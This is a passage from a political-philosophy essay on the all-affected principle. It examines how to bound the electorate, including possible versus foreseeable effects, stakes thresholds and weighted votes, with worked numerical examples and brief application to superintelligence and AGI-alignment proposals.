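Arrhenius applies the word "actual" to the agenda. Miller had argued that if we include everyone a decision might possibly affect, the demos will expand with every possibility raised in the discussion, and only a universal electorate is sure to avoid the circle. Arrhenius calls this a false dichotomy. He would include the people whose interests are at stake in the choice at hand and leave out those who would have had a stake only in some other choice. So he accepts Goodin's step from the winning option to all the options on the ballot, but not the further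 step to every ballot that someone might have drawn up.

Under Arrhenius's test, whoever writes the ballot also determines the electorate. If the council lists only two fields, both beside Southby, Northby has no stake in which field gets the tip, so it gets no vote. But Northby had a great deal at stake when the council wrote the list. Arrhenius could treat writing the list as an earlier decision with its own affected people, which would give both villages a claim to a say in it. His test would remain coherent, but the number of people it includes would then depend on what the council might have listed.

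Measuring stakes across the options also answers a related worry, which Arrhenius says he at first found more troubling than Whelan's regress. If your vote will decide between two outcomes, then how you vote affects me, and the all-affected principle seems to give me a say in your vote. A ballot on how you should vote would affect other people in turn, and so on. Arrhenius imagines three people. Outcome A is worth 1 to the first two and 0 to the third, and outcome B reverses these values. Each person has one unit at stake, so each gets one vote. If they held a ballot on how the first person should vote, the result would still be A or B and each person would have the same stake, so the ballot would reproduce the original one. He also suggests that people have a fundamental interest in controlling their own votes, which would stop the regress at its first step.

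Another repair is to openly give up the actual reading. In *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, Hultin Rosenberg (2020) finds it implausible to include only those a state's policies affect, and equally implausible to include everyone any possible decision might affect. He would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. A state's powers are generally settled before any particular vote, so the membership of the demos doesn't depend on the result. But those powers cover many decisions the state will never take. His proposal is therefore a restricted form of the possible reading, and its restrictions need defending.

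Ludvig Beckman proposes a different solution, which is to count legal effects instead of practical ones. In a passage that Lagerspetz quotes, Beckman argues that a decision affects everyone within a jurisdiction equally because it subjects them all to the same authority, so we can know beforehand whom it will affect. Lagerspetz replies that this is true only by stipulation, if at all, because many laws make no practical difference to most of the people they bind.

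The circularity can also arise in legal versions of the principle. Koenig-Archibugi points out that including only the people a government actually coerces would be incoherent for Goodin's reason, because whether a government uses coercion depends on who makes the decision. He would look instead at whether the government has the capacity to coerce someone, but he admits that this can be very difficult to distinguish from a capacity to affect people's interests in general. Beckman's version avoids the circularity as long as the jurisdiction's borders are settled. It gives no clear answer when the vote is about those borders, as in a referendum on secession, because the result determines whom the law will bind.

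### Judging a decision afterwards

Once the county has chosen a site, anyone can see which village is beside the tip and ask whether its residents had a vote. A defender of the actual reading might therefore use it only as a standard for judging decisions afterwards, and find another procedure for drawing up the electorate. Arrhenius's distinction between an ideal and a decision method lends some support to this approach. He says it would be silly to reject a criterion for being tall because we cannot measure height exactly.

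The comparison with height is limited, because a person has some height whether or not we can measure it, but the tip has no stable electorate that a better instrument could discover. If the standard is that all and only the affected people should have voted, every possible ballot on the tip fails it. Perhaps there are decisions that nobody can take rightly. But if every option fails equally, the county cannot use the standard to conclude that a joint ballot would have been better than letting Northby decide alone.

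The standard works better without the word "only". It then requires that everyone the decision affected had a vote, but allows additional voters. In symbols, A(C(E)) must be a subset of E. The joint ballot on the tip passes, because Southby voted even though it lost. A ballot held in either village alone fails. Most people would probably want these verdicts, which rely entirely on actual effects. Goodin's fallback schemes of appeals and compensation seem to need a similar judgement, made once the losses are known.

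The circularity objection therefore does not refute this weaker standard, but the case of A and B still counts against it. If Northby votes alone and awards itself the clinic, the vote meets the standard because nothing in Southby changed. A small group would also meet it if they used a superintelligence to enrich themselves and left everyone else as they were. Any decision to leave things alone meets the standard too, whoever makes it. A Swedish vote to keep the Barsebäck reactors running would have affected no Danes by this measure, even though closing them would have removed a danger to Copenhagen.

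An organiser also can't be sure of meeting the standard just by predicting the result, because she doesn't know how people will vote. If she leaves out anyone whom some option on the ballot would affect, that option may win, and she will have excluded someone whom the decision did affect. The smallest electorate certain to meet the standard is everyone whom at least one option would affect. This is D(O), the demos that the possible reading gives for the same ballot. Even an organiser who cares only about actual effects therefore has a reason to use the possible reading when she draws up the voter list.

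## Possible, probable and foreseeable effects

An organiser who adopts the possible reading still has to decide which possibilities count. People who live beside a planned reactor have something at stake in whether a government builds it. People whom it could harm only through a freak chain of events have a much weaker claim, if they have one at all. The philosopher Nancy Fraser, whom Koenig-Archibugi quotes, rejects the all-affected principle partly because of the butterfly effect, "which holds that everyone is affected by everything." Her objection relies on a very loose sense of "possible". An effect can be possible in at least four senses:

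- A *logically possible* effect is one that we can describe without contradiction.
- A *feasible* effect is one that the laws of nature allow, given what the decision-maker is able to do.
- A *probable* effect is one that would more likely than not follow if the decision-maker chose the option.
- A *foreseeable* effect is one that a careful decision-maker could identify beforehand from the evidence then available.

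Every feasible effect is logically possible, but probable and foreseeable effects only partly overlap. An effect may be probable even though nobody could have known about it, or foreseeable even though it is very unlikely.

### A reactor near a border

Reactors are a standard example in this literature, as Lagerspetz notes, because they impose risks on people who had no part in approving them. Suppose a parliament must decide whether to build a reactor ten kilometres from the country's border. The reactor would lower electricity bills for all 5 million people in the country. Its cooling water would warm a river where 3,000 people across the border fish for a living. A crack in the rock, which no survey method of the time could find, would almost certainly carry waste into the wells of another 2,000 foreigners.

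A foreign city of 600,000 lies downwind of the reactor, and engineers estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that an accident would empty it during the reactor's life. There is also a tiny chance that a process unknown to physics would spread fallout over another 30 million people. The table shows which of these groups would belong to the demos if we counted only one kind of effect at a time.

| Group | People | Logically possible | Feasible | Probable | Foreseeable |
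|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with lower bills | 5,000,000 | in | in | in | in |
| Fishers on the river | 3,000 | in | in | in | in |
| Villagers with wells | 2,000 | in | in | in | out |
| City downwind | 600,000 | in | in | out | in |
| Region open to the unknown process | 30,000,000 | in | in | out | out |
| Everyone else | about 8 billion | in | out | out | out |
| **Size of the demos** | | about 8 billion | 35,605,000 | 5,005,000 | 5,603,000 |

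Counting logically possible effects includes everyone in the world, since we can tell a consistent story in which the reactor harms any given person. We could tell a similar story about opening a window, so it is hard to see how such a story gives anyone a stake in the reactor. Counting feasible effects is more sensible, but nobody could use that test to draw up a list of voters. The 30 million people are at risk from a process that nobody has discovered, so nobody can work out where they live.

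Counting only probable effects excludes the city. Lagerspetz seems to accept a result of this kind when he restates the principle as an equal right for competent adults whose interests a decision is "likely" to affect significantly. But the city is in roughly the same position as Copenhagen across from Barsebäck, and such cases are a large part of the principle's appeal. One could reply that living under a risk is itself an effect, which the city is certain to suffer. That would include the city again, along with the 30 million, who live under a far smaller risk.

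Arrhenius also suggests matching each person's influence to the probability that their interests are at stake. He expects this would leave the vast majority of people with little or no influence over most decisions. The 600,000 city residents would together have as much influence as 600 people who were certain to suffer the same harm. That would protect them poorly against 5 million people who want cheaper electricity, unless influence also depended on how much each person stood to lose.

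If only people who will foreseeably be affected can vote, the city's residents stay in the electorate and the villagers are excluded, even though the villagers will almost certainly lose their water. The villagers have a real grievance, but even an honest organiser could not have put them on the roll, because their loss was not foreseeable. Compensation after the event, which Goodin proposed as a third-best arrangement, suits them better than a vote.

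All these figures assume that the parliament can only build the reactor or build nothing. But if the reactor costs $6 billion, the parliament could give that money to strangers instead, as the town could with its $600,000, and the benefit to each recipient would be both probable and foreseeable. Once such gifts count as options, the demos is again about 8 billion people, whether we count possible, probable or foreseeable effects. A theorist who wants a smaller electorate therefore has to limit which options count as well as which effects count.

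### What a state may do and can do

Hultin Rosenberg's proposal counts only the foreseeable consequences of decisions within the state's legal authority and capacity. *Democratic enfranchisement beyond citizenship* (Zimmermann 2018) uses the term "narrow possibilism", which would suit all these intermediate positions.

Critics object that the all-affected principle is incoherent, that it would keep changing the composition of the demos and that it would let in too many people. They have treated such objections as fatal to every version of the principle. Hultin Rosenberg's doctoral thesis, *The All-Affected Principle and its Critics*, argues that they damage only particular versions. The first two apply most naturally to the version based on actual effects, and the third to the widest version based on possible effects.

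Each of his conditions excludes some people from the electorate. The foreseeability condition excludes the villagers and the 30 million. The authority condition excludes people whom the state could affect only by acting unlawfully. If a treaty forbids the parliament to divert the border river, farmers who would lose their crops to a diversion have no claim to a vote on that ground. The capacity condition excludes people whom the state could affect only by acting beyond its means. A small country may be legally free to build forty reactors, but if it can afford only one, the possible effects of the other thirty-nine don't entitle anyone to a vote.

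The thesis also counts people foreseeably affected by a "non-decision", meaning something the state could do but does not. This would include the Danes across from Barsebäck for every year in which Sweden kept the plant open. The thesis counts only people able to participate, which excludes infants and the unborn.

Like Dahl, Hultin Rosenberg attaches membership to the state and not to each decision. If L is the set of everything the state may lawfully do and is able to do, and F(x) is the set of people whom option x would foreseeably affect, the demos is:

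D(L) = ⋃ F(x), for every x in L

This gives the state one fairly stable electorate, which answers the complaint about constant change. But because the formula covers all of the state's business, someone included because of a reactor also gets a vote on schools.

The electorate may also be much larger than the conditions suggest. A rich state usually has the legal authority to pay for clinics abroad and to admit immigrants, and it can afford to do much of both. The benefits to a patient in Malawi would be foreseeable, so she seems to belong to the demos. If non-decisions count, she belongs to it even if the parliament never discusses funding her clinic. The same is true of patients in many other countries. The three conditions would keep a town council's demos small, but probably not a wealthy country's.

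A defender could require the decision itself to be foreseeable, as well as its consequences. This would exclude most of the patients from the electorate, since nobody expects the parliament to build most of these clinics. But they would be excluded because the present voters are unlikely to help them, so membership would again depend on how the existing electorate behaves. This is very close to the circularity that Hultin Rosenberg set out to avoid.

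### Decisions that narrow later decisions

Unlike a rich parliament, most officials have very little room to act. Koenig-Archibugi builds on this fact in his reply to Goodin, arguing that earlier decisions shrink the possible agenda. He calls a decision "upstream" if it restricts the agenda of a later, "downstream" one. A donor may limit how much an official can spend, a statute may limit the official's authority, and shared beliefs about what is desirable may keep some ideas from coming up at all.

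In the notation of the six-step argument, let G₁ be what an upstream decision leaves of the possible agenda G, and G₂ what a further decision leaves of G₁. Removing options can only take people out of the demos, so:

D(G) ⊇ D(G₁) ⊇ D(G₂)

Koenig-Archibugi applied the idea to international policy on child labour, which he divided into four stages. The first was the framing of children's work as a problem that governments should tackle together. Reformers began to see it this way in the nineteenth century, partly because they feared that a country acting alone to ban child labour would lose trade to its competitors. The view that came to dominate, which he calls abolitionist, relies on legal bans, inspections and poverty relief. He holds that the framing affected virtually everyone, because the attention and money could have gone to many other causes, such as wider access to medicines or the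 funding of contemporary classical music.

Governments then had to choose an institution to handle labour standards. In the 1990s the United States tried to bring the standards into the World Trade Organization, which could have enforced them with trade sanctions. Almost all developing countries resisted, and the main role stayed with the International Labour Organization (ILO), which cannot impose such sanctions. Linking the standards to trade might have changed jobs and incomes across most economic sectors, so Koenig-Archibugi thinks this choice, too, affected most people in the world.

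Fewer people were affected at the stage of policy design. Between 1999 and 2003, the ILO supported projects in six Indian districts to move 10,000 children out of hazardous work and into temporary schools that would prepare them for ordinary ones. The ILO, the Indian government and donors including Sweden and Britain negotiated the design. In the last stage, the District Collector, the senior local official, was mainly responsible for implementation in the district of Mirzapur. By then, in this example, the children, their families and their villages had a great deal at stake, while stockbrokers in London and fishermen in Okinawa had nothing significant at stake.

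Koenig-Archibugi interviewed about 60 parents in four of the Mirzapur villages. They liked the temporary schools, where teachers turned up and pupils got a midday meal, and were angry when the schools closed as planned. They would have preferred a longer-lasting system, but nobody had involved them in the design. When he asked what they could have done about a bad teacher, they invariably answered "nothing". He found a democratic deficit at all four stages.

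The study supports his claim that research can identify the people a tightly constrained official might affect. It provides less evidence about powerful bodies, because a district officer with a fixed budget and closing date is about as constrained as a decision-maker can be.

Goodin could reply by pointing to his phrase "any proposal for proposals". A decision that takes options off an agenda affects everyone whom those options would have helped or harmed, so it needs its own demos, which may include the whole world. Koenig-Archibugi largely agrees. He says that participation in framing problems and choosing institutions should be very inclusive, and that giving people a say in later decisions cannot make up for excluding others from earlier ones. Consulting the villagers about their teachers would not have repaired the choice between the two organisations. He disagrees with Goodin only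 about the later decisions, and he seems right about those.

He would concentrate reform on the choice of institutions. Control over framing is spread so widely that it is hard to say who should answer to whom. Officials further down are easy to identify, but they have so little power that controlling them more closely may not achieve much.

### Applying the principle to rules

Applying the all-affected principle only to second-order rules, which determine who makes decisions and how, would also avoid a worldwide vote on every reactor. *The boundaries of transnational democracy*, a 2012 article in the *Review of International Studies*, discusses this as one of three possible replacements for the usual version of the principle. The others are to draw boundaries that maximise everyone's autonomy and to include everyone subject to the law. The article ends by exploring how far this last option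 would support democracy across borders.

A second-order rule might require a joint ballot of everyone who lives within fifty kilometres of a proposed reactor, whatever their nationality. Everyone the rule could affect would have a say in making it. Ballot organisers could then apply the rule without investigating who had what at stake.

A standing rule would avoid a problem that *The boundaries of transnational democracy* identifies in the usual version of the all-affected principle. If everyone affected by a decision must have a vote on it, we must either redraw the electorate for every issue or ensure that a community's decisions affect only its own members, and affect them equally. Redrawing the electorate each time is unworkable, and a country with a nuclear reactor on its border can hardly confine the effects of its decisions to its own people.

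The same article also raises the main objection, that deciding who belongs to a demos itself affects people. A rule about reactors affects everyone who lives near a border or might move to one, and a rule for allocating public decisions in general would affect everybody. The objection also applies to *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), which uses the principle to choose the procedures that set political boundaries. The 2012 article quotes the political theorist Brian Barry on the claim that women alone should control policy on reproduction. Barry replies that whether an issue affects only one group is itself a controversy "on which everyone can properly take a position."

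The electorate for the most general rules would probably be the whole world or close to it, as Goodin would expect, but it would vote on far fewer questions than he envisaged.

The second-order proposal is more drastic than Koenig-Archibugi's in one respect. His still requires asking, at each later decision, whom the remaining options could affect. Under the second-order proposal, that question matters only when people make the rule. Suppose a worldwide majority adopts a rule that leaves each reactor to the country that builds it. The city downwind then has no vote on the reactor, and the principle gives its residents no ground for complaint, because they took part in making the rule and lost. Their grievance is the same as in the Barsebäck case, except that a worldwide majority has approved their exclusion. Forbidding rules that exclude people with a serious stake would prevent this, but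 it would bring back the need to examine the effects of individual decisions.

### Who could remove the limit

Whether any of these limits answers Goodin depends largely on who could remove it. Nobody can change the laws of nature, so it is principled to exclude people whom a decision could not physically affect, since they have nothing at stake. Foreseeability is also a principled limit, because nobody can be at fault for leaving out voters whose stake no one could have discovered. But the test must be what a careful inquiry would have found. Otherwise a parliament could keep the villagers off the electoral roll by refusing to survey the rock.

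The District Collector of Mirzapur could not change the project's budget or closing date, and these limits properly reduced the number of people with a claim to a say in his decisions. But other people had set the limits, and everyone has a claim to take part in setting them. Agenda restrictions and second-order rules both move the expansion of the electorate to a higher level of decision in this way. They reduce how often everyone is entitled to vote, but the electorate for the highest-level decisions is still worldwide.

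A parliament does not reduce the demos by passing a restriction that it can repeal. Suppose it passes a law to spend public money only at home, and then debates the $6 billion reactor. If the same majority can repeal that law next week, giving the money to strangers abroad is still one of its options. A restriction reduces the demos only if it is backed by a constitution, treaty or court with authority over the parliament, and the parliament obeys.

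Legal authority is therefore a weaker limit than it appears, and it fails where people most need protection. If a state can flood a neighbouring valley and might well break the law to do so, the people there are in danger but get no vote under Hultin Rosenberg's rule. He could fairly reply that nobody should vote on whether to flood the valley, and that its people need courts rather than votes. That is persuasive for grave wrongs, which should be ruled out because they are wrong, whoever would vote for them. It is less persuasive for the clinic in Malawi, which a state might place outside its own powers merely to save money.

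The principle behind the capacity condition is sound, because an option that nobody can carry out gives nobody a stake. How many people the condition excludes depends entirely on how weak the decision-maker is. It excludes nearly everyone from a district office's decisions, far fewer people from a rich state's, and perhaps hardly anyone from a superintelligence's.

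## Stakes thresholds and weighted votes

Goodin's six steps leave out how much each person has at stake. Including it might avoid a worldwide electorate, or at least stop one from overruling the people with the most to lose.

There are two ways to do this. A stakes threshold gives one vote to everyone with at least a certain amount at stake and no vote to anyone else. Weighted voting gives a vote to everyone with any stake at all, but makes it count for more when the stake is larger. If sᵢ is the size of person i's stake in a decision, a threshold of t admits everyone for whom sᵢ ≥ t. Under weighted voting, person i's share of the total vote is:

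sᵢ / S, where S is the sum of everyone's stakes

### A threshold of basic interests

*Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray 2024) includes Warren's case for a threshold and Goodin's latest defence of equal votes. Warren would count only effects on two basic interests, self-development and self-determination. Self-development means acquiring the capabilities needed to realise one's potential, and self-determination means governing one's own life and joining with others to govern what they share. Both depend heavily on food, shelter, education and security, but not on getting a seat at a new film, so failing to get one gives nobody a claim to a say.

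Warren offers this as an answer to Goodin. He thinks the worldwide electorate follows only if every effect, however small, entitles people to an equal say, specifically a vote. In his view, a person's claim to a say grows with the effect on their basic interests, and voting is only one way to meet it. People can also argue in public, protest, go to court or support an advocacy group. He expects separate, overlapping institutions to handle matters such as trade, migration and food security, each answering to the people whose basic interests it affects.

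A threshold like this would exclude many citizens as well as foreigners. In the reactor vote, it would keep the fishers but exclude most of the 5 million residents if they stood to gain only a slightly lower bill. Lagerspetz points out that most decisions within a state significantly affect only some of its people, such as farmers, the elderly or families with children. Theorists who use the all-affected principle to argue for including foreigners seldom mention how many citizens it might exclude.

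The threshold is also a weaker reply to Goodin's argument than Warren suggests. The town with $600,000 to spend could transform the housing or education of almost anyone in the world by giving that person all the money, so even this threshold keeps the electorate small only if something else limits the town's options.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey proposed that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They measure stakes by how far the options would change a person's chances of flourishing. They consider money too narrow a measure, and merely feeling strongly about an issue doesn't entitle anyone to extra power. Their rule determines both who belongs to the demos and how much influence each member has, because a person with no stake gets no power.

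Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue first from equal respect, which people usually take to support equal votes. They think it does so only when stakes are roughly equal, as may be the case in a general election. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes put the people with the most to lose under the control of people who hardly care. Their second argument is from autonomy, since people have more control over their lives if they have more power over the decisions that matter most to them.

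Their third argument is a mathematical result. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be a function that can give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. In a choice between x and y, each person gets this many votes:

| f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y)) |

Suppose everyone votes for the option that serves them better. The votes for x then add up to everything its supporters would gain from x, and the votes for y add up to everything the others would lose from x. So x wins exactly when:

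Σ f(Iᵢ(x)) > Σ f(Iᵢ(y))

Weighted voting therefore always selects the option with the higher total of interests. It also prevents the cycles that can arise under ordinary majority voting, where majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each option has a single total, so the options can be ranked by their totals without a cycle.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even officials who could measure stakes this precisely would need a vote to find the best option, because a stake shows how much a decision matters to someone but not which option she prefers. Officials can know that a new road matters most to the people who live beside it without knowing whether those people want it. A superintelligence might know both. The vote would then add no information, though Brighouse and Fleurbaey could still defend it as a way of recognising people as agents who run their own lives.

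Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also defend proportional votes and add that a person's weight in one decision should not depend on their weight in any other. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who don't. The table adds numbers to their example for what each person would gain or lose if a proposal passed.

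| | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +10 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +10 |

With equal votes, every proposal loses by two to one. Yet each person would gain 8 if all three passed, so everyone would prefer the opposite result. If votes are proportional to stakes, every proposal passes by 10 to 2.

Angell and Huseby want each decision treated separately, so they disagree with a 2014 proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total amount of voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians and acquire the same stake in Australian border rules. Because France is more powerful than Sweden, Albert already has more power over the world, so under the proposal his vote in Australia would have to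 count for less than Brita's. Angell and Huseby find this unfair because the Australian rules matter equally to Albert and Brita.

They also object to the way Brighouse and Fleurbaey bring social justice into the measurement of stakes. On their reading, two people who are equally well off would get equal votes even if a decision affected one of them greatly and the other barely. This doesn't fit the formula, which measures the difference the decision would make and so gives the first person many more votes. Their better objection is that people disagree about what justice requires, so weights that already assume one answer prevent voters from deciding the question.

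### Goodin's case for equal votes

In his 2024 chapter, Goodin defends "one person, one vote" while accepting that people's stakes differ from issue to issue. Voters usually elect representatives who decide many issues. One voter may care more about schools and another about water, but if these differences roughly balance out, everyone has about the same stake in the election as a whole, so equal votes are also proportional to stakes.

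For example, each person has a total of 12 units at stake across the three proposals, and a candidate who promised to pass all three would win unanimously. Equal votes on the whole package would therefore produce the same result as weighted votes on each proposal.

But balanced stakes do not guarantee that result. A rival candidate could promise to pass X and Y and drop Z. A and B would vote for this plan because each would gain 9 instead of 8, but C would lose 2, even though she has as much at stake as they do. A third candidate could then win over A and C by offering X and Z, so C's position might improve at the next election. A small group whose votes no majority ever needed could not expect that. Weighted votes on each proposal protect C because her 10 units outweigh A's and B's combined stakes whenever Z comes up.

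Goodin admits that his argument may fail for bodies with a single purpose, such as a water board. A farmer who irrigates has more at stake in its decisions than a neighbour who uses water only at home, and the board makes no other decisions in which the neighbour might have more at stake. Merging a few such boards may not help, since some people could have more at stake in all of them. He concludes that a polity that crosses borders should deal with many different matters if it is to give everyone an equal vote.

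A superintelligence would meet that requirement better than any existing international body, because it might decide almost anything. It is less clear whether people's stakes would balance. Decisions about climate, food, medicine and work could all put more at stake for a family with no savings, living on land barely above sea level, than for a rich family inland. Adding more subjects would increase the difference between the two families' stakes.

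Warren agrees with Goodin about votes, but for a different reason. He finds the logic of proportional votes compelling but thinks no public would accept them as legitimate, because people regard an equal vote as recognition of their equal worth. Unequal votes would look like different classes of citizenship. They might also weaken support for the welfare state, because taxpayers would fund programmes over which they had less say. Warren would keep votes equal and let other kinds of influence vary. For example, in existing democracies every citizen has an equal right to schooling for their children, but parent-teacher associations give parents an additional voice.

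### Voters with nothing at stake

If everyone gets an equal vote, some voters will be people the decision doesn't affect. Lagerspetz quotes Goodin's 2007 argument that enfranchising them "makes no difference to the political outcome." If people vote only on their interests, those with nothing at stake are as likely to vote one way as the other. Out of a million such people, about 500,000 would vote for each side, so their votes would cancel out and leave the decision to the people with something at stake.

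Votes cast at random by people with no stake in a decision cancel out on average, but not in every vote. Suppose a power company wants to flood a valley, and all 1,000 residents vote against the plan. A million people with no interest in the valley also vote, each by tossing a coin. The expected margin among the million is zero, but its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results vary from the average, is √1,000,000 = 1,000 votes. The residents lose whenever the random votes favour flooding by more than 1,000, which happens about 16% of the time.

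With 8 billion coin-tossers, the standard deviation of the margin is about 89,000 votes, and the valley loses almost half the time, about as often as if its residents hadn't voted. But the random margin grows only with the square root of the electorate, so about 147,000 people voting as one would win 95% of the time.

A slight lean among the unaffected does much more damage, because the expected margin it produces grows in proportion to their number. If each of the million has a 50.1% chance of voting for the flood, their expected margin is 2,000 votes and the valley loses about 84% of the time. The same lean among 8 billion people produces an expected margin of 16 million.

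| Unaffected people who vote | Chance that each votes for the flood | How often the valley loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 16% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 49.6% |
| 1 million | 50.1% | 84% |
| 8 billion | 50.1% | practically always |
| 10,000 (the rest of the million abstain) | 50.1% | practically never |

As the last row suggests, abstention could save Goodin's claim. Lagerspetz thinks that people who vote only on their interests would stay at home if they had none at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that low turnout can make equal votes work like votes weighted in proportion to stakes. A minority of 40% with a great deal at stake will win if more than a third of the other 60% don't vote.

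In a worldwide electorate, though, nearly everyone would have to abstain. If 99% of 8 billion people abstained, the remaining 80 million, with the same slight lean, would still outvote the valley by a wide margin. Those who did vote would probably have strong opinions about a valley they had never seen. Lagerspetz mentions deep-rooted prejudices, mistaken ideas about one's own interests and "nosy" preferences about how others live. Prejudices tend to push many voters in the same direction, so they do not cancel out.

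Lagerspetz adds that if including the unaffected were harmless, a large country could annex a small one without harming its people, provided it gave them the vote, and demands for autonomy within a democracy would be pointless. He objects that a minority would then govern itself only as long as the majority's preferences happened to allow it. Goodin's 2024 chapter leaves purely local matters to local voters. This would avoid the problem in the valley, but it is hard to justify if including everyone makes no difference.

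### A thousand people against eight billion

Weighted voting solves the problem of the coin-tossers, because people with no stake get no votes. It doesn't protect the valley from people with very small stakes. Suppose the flooded valley would provide slightly cheaper electricity to everyone on earth. Each of the 1,000 residents has a stake of 100, because they would lose their homes, and each of the other 8 billion people has a stake of 0.01:

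1,000 × 100 = 100,000

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 80,000,000

The valley loses by 800 to 1, even though each resident's vote counts for ten thousand times as much as an outsider's.

Weighted voting is supposed to produce this result under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, since it selects the option with the higher total. Their function f can give priority to the badly off, but it would have to multiply the residents' stakes by more than 800 to change the result, and if the priority is finite, a large enough number of outsiders will still prevail. Angell and Huseby would object to flooding the valley because they hold that equal moral worth forbids sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme cases. But this is a separate limit on what voters may decide, and the weights don't enforce it.

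A threshold of 1 would protect the valley because only its residents could vote. Giving them a veto would also protect it. Arrhenius suggests that people might have different forms of influence depending on what they have at stake, from a right to speak or make proposals to a weighted vote and sometimes a veto. The 8 billion could then argue for cheaper electricity without having the power to flood anyone's home.

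Two recent AI proposals raise the same choice between adding up stakes and protecting the people with the most to lose. *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, August 2025) proposes that developers align artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a process that responds to every person's whole set of values. Outcomes would depend on how many people care about something and how much they care. John hopes this would avoid the tyranny of the majority and leave some place in the future for whatever each person values.

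That hope depends on how the process combines people's values. John compares the ideal to preference utilitarianism, which adds up how far each option satisfies people's preferences, and the valley's residents would lose under that method. He also mentions bargaining theory, which looks for agreements that everyone prefers to no deal. The residents could then refuse the plan, as long as they would keep their homes if the talks failed. Deep democracy also counts caring about something as a stake, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey expressly reject. If billions of people cared a little about how the residents worshipped or dressed, their combined feelings might decide the matter.

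The second proposal relies on consent. In *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) sets out a rule for decisions among several agents and explores it with learning programs that share resources. The basic principle is that nobody should be bound by a commitment they did not authorise, and each person's standing should depend on their stake. Farzulla considers a decision authorised when the people who consent hold at least a fraction θ of all the stakes.

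If the whole world except the valley agrees to the flood, the consenting share is 80,000,000 out of 80,100,000, or 99.88%, so the plan passes even if θ is 99%. The principle itself requires θ = 1, which lets the valley block the plan, but also lets anyone else with a stake block it, including a person who would save a fraction of a cent on electricity. Farzulla notes that under unanimity, the size of a stake makes no difference once it is above zero. The weights therefore matter only at lower thresholds, where they fail to protect the valley. He proposes removing violations of protected rights from the options before counting consent, because otherwise "a large sum of small benefits" could authorise them.

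### Who measures the stakes

Any stakes threshold can be criticized as arbitrary. With a threshold of 1, a person with a stake of 0.99 gets no vote, while someone with a stake of 1 gets the same vote as a person who might lose her home. A voting age is arbitrary in a similar way. Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend age limits by arguing that children acquire competence at similar ages, so waiting carries no stigma. Unlike a child, a person just below a stakes threshold might never get a vote.

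Where stakes are very unequal, however, the exact threshold may not matter. Any threshold above 0.01 and no higher than 100 gives the same electorate for the flooding of the valley. Weighted voting needs much more precise figures. The two sides would tie if each outsider's stake were 0.0000125, so the valley wins if the true figure is 0.00001 and loses if it is 0.00002. Nobody could plausibly measure the value of a tiny saving on electricity that accurately, which is a strong reason to prefer a threshold in a worldwide electorate.

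A more serious problem is that small losses add up. Suppose the 1,000 residents want a project that would bring each of them a benefit of 100 and everyone else a loss of 0.01. With a threshold of 1, only the residents would vote, and they could impose a total loss of 80 million on the rest of the world for a total benefit of 100,000. After ten thousand such decisions, each outsider would have lost 100 units, as much as the valley's residents would lose with their homes, without ever having a vote. A system that made millions of decisions could do this without anyone intending it. A threshold therefore has to apply to standing rules and to the combined effect of many decisions, as well as to each decision separately.

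Both methods also need someone to determine what people have at stake. Asking them invites exaggeration, as Goodin warns, because a larger stake brings more votes. Giving everyone the same number of points each year to spend on the issues they choose would discourage this, since points spent on one vote can't be used on another. But the 8 billion could defeat the valley even if each resident spent 100 points and each outsider spent a hundredth of a point.

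Farzulla also warns that a stake may combine things with no common scale, such as money, dignity and irreversible harm. He recommends repeating the calculation with every plausible measure and every plausible list of affected people. If the decision passes every time, the dispute about measurement doesn't matter. If it passes only sometimes, the result depends on the choice of measure or list, which the calculation cannot settle.

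In the past, the people who made that choice usually favoured the rich. Lagerspetz says that voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Prussia divided voters into three classes by the taxes they paid, and each class chose a third of the electors. The upper two classes contained only 13 to 20% of adult men but could dominate politics. Defenders of such systems argued that public decisions had a greater effect on people with more property. Lagerspetz thinks this ruling-class ideology was at least consistent and doubts that anything in the all-affected principle rules it out.

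Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money isn't necessarily a large interest. A billionaire with an investment at risk may have less at stake than a few poor people who would lose a place important to their way of life. They also think autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They concede that some rich people, having more interests, would still have more influence than some poor ones. Their reply answers the objection about a property franchise only if whoever assigns the weights shares their view of what matters.

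Lagerspetz argues that every scheme of this kind takes for granted what people argue about in politics: what the issues are, whose interests they affect, how much, and how to balance those interests fairly. People could vote on these questions first, but that vote could not use the weights or threshold it was meant to establish. Following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, Lagerspetz suggests that simple majority rule is widely accepted because it doesn't require people to settle such disputes before they vote. If a superintelligence applied one measure of stakes to all its decisions, almost everyone would have a large stake in the choice of measure. The most natural way to adopt a threshold or a system of weights would therefore be to give everyone one equal vote, even though the result might keep most of the world out of later decisions.

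## Which of a superintelligence's decisions reach everyone

In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin argues that as states become better able to affect distant people, the all-affected principle gives more of those people a vote. No state could match the reach of a superintelligence, but that reach alone does not give everyone a vote on everything it does. Goodin adds in the same chapter that the principle determines only who should vote on matters that a vote should settle, and that other principles have to determine which matters those are. On most readings of the principle, a person's claim to a vote also depends on what a given decision would do, rather than on what the system is able to do.

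### One actor cooling the planet

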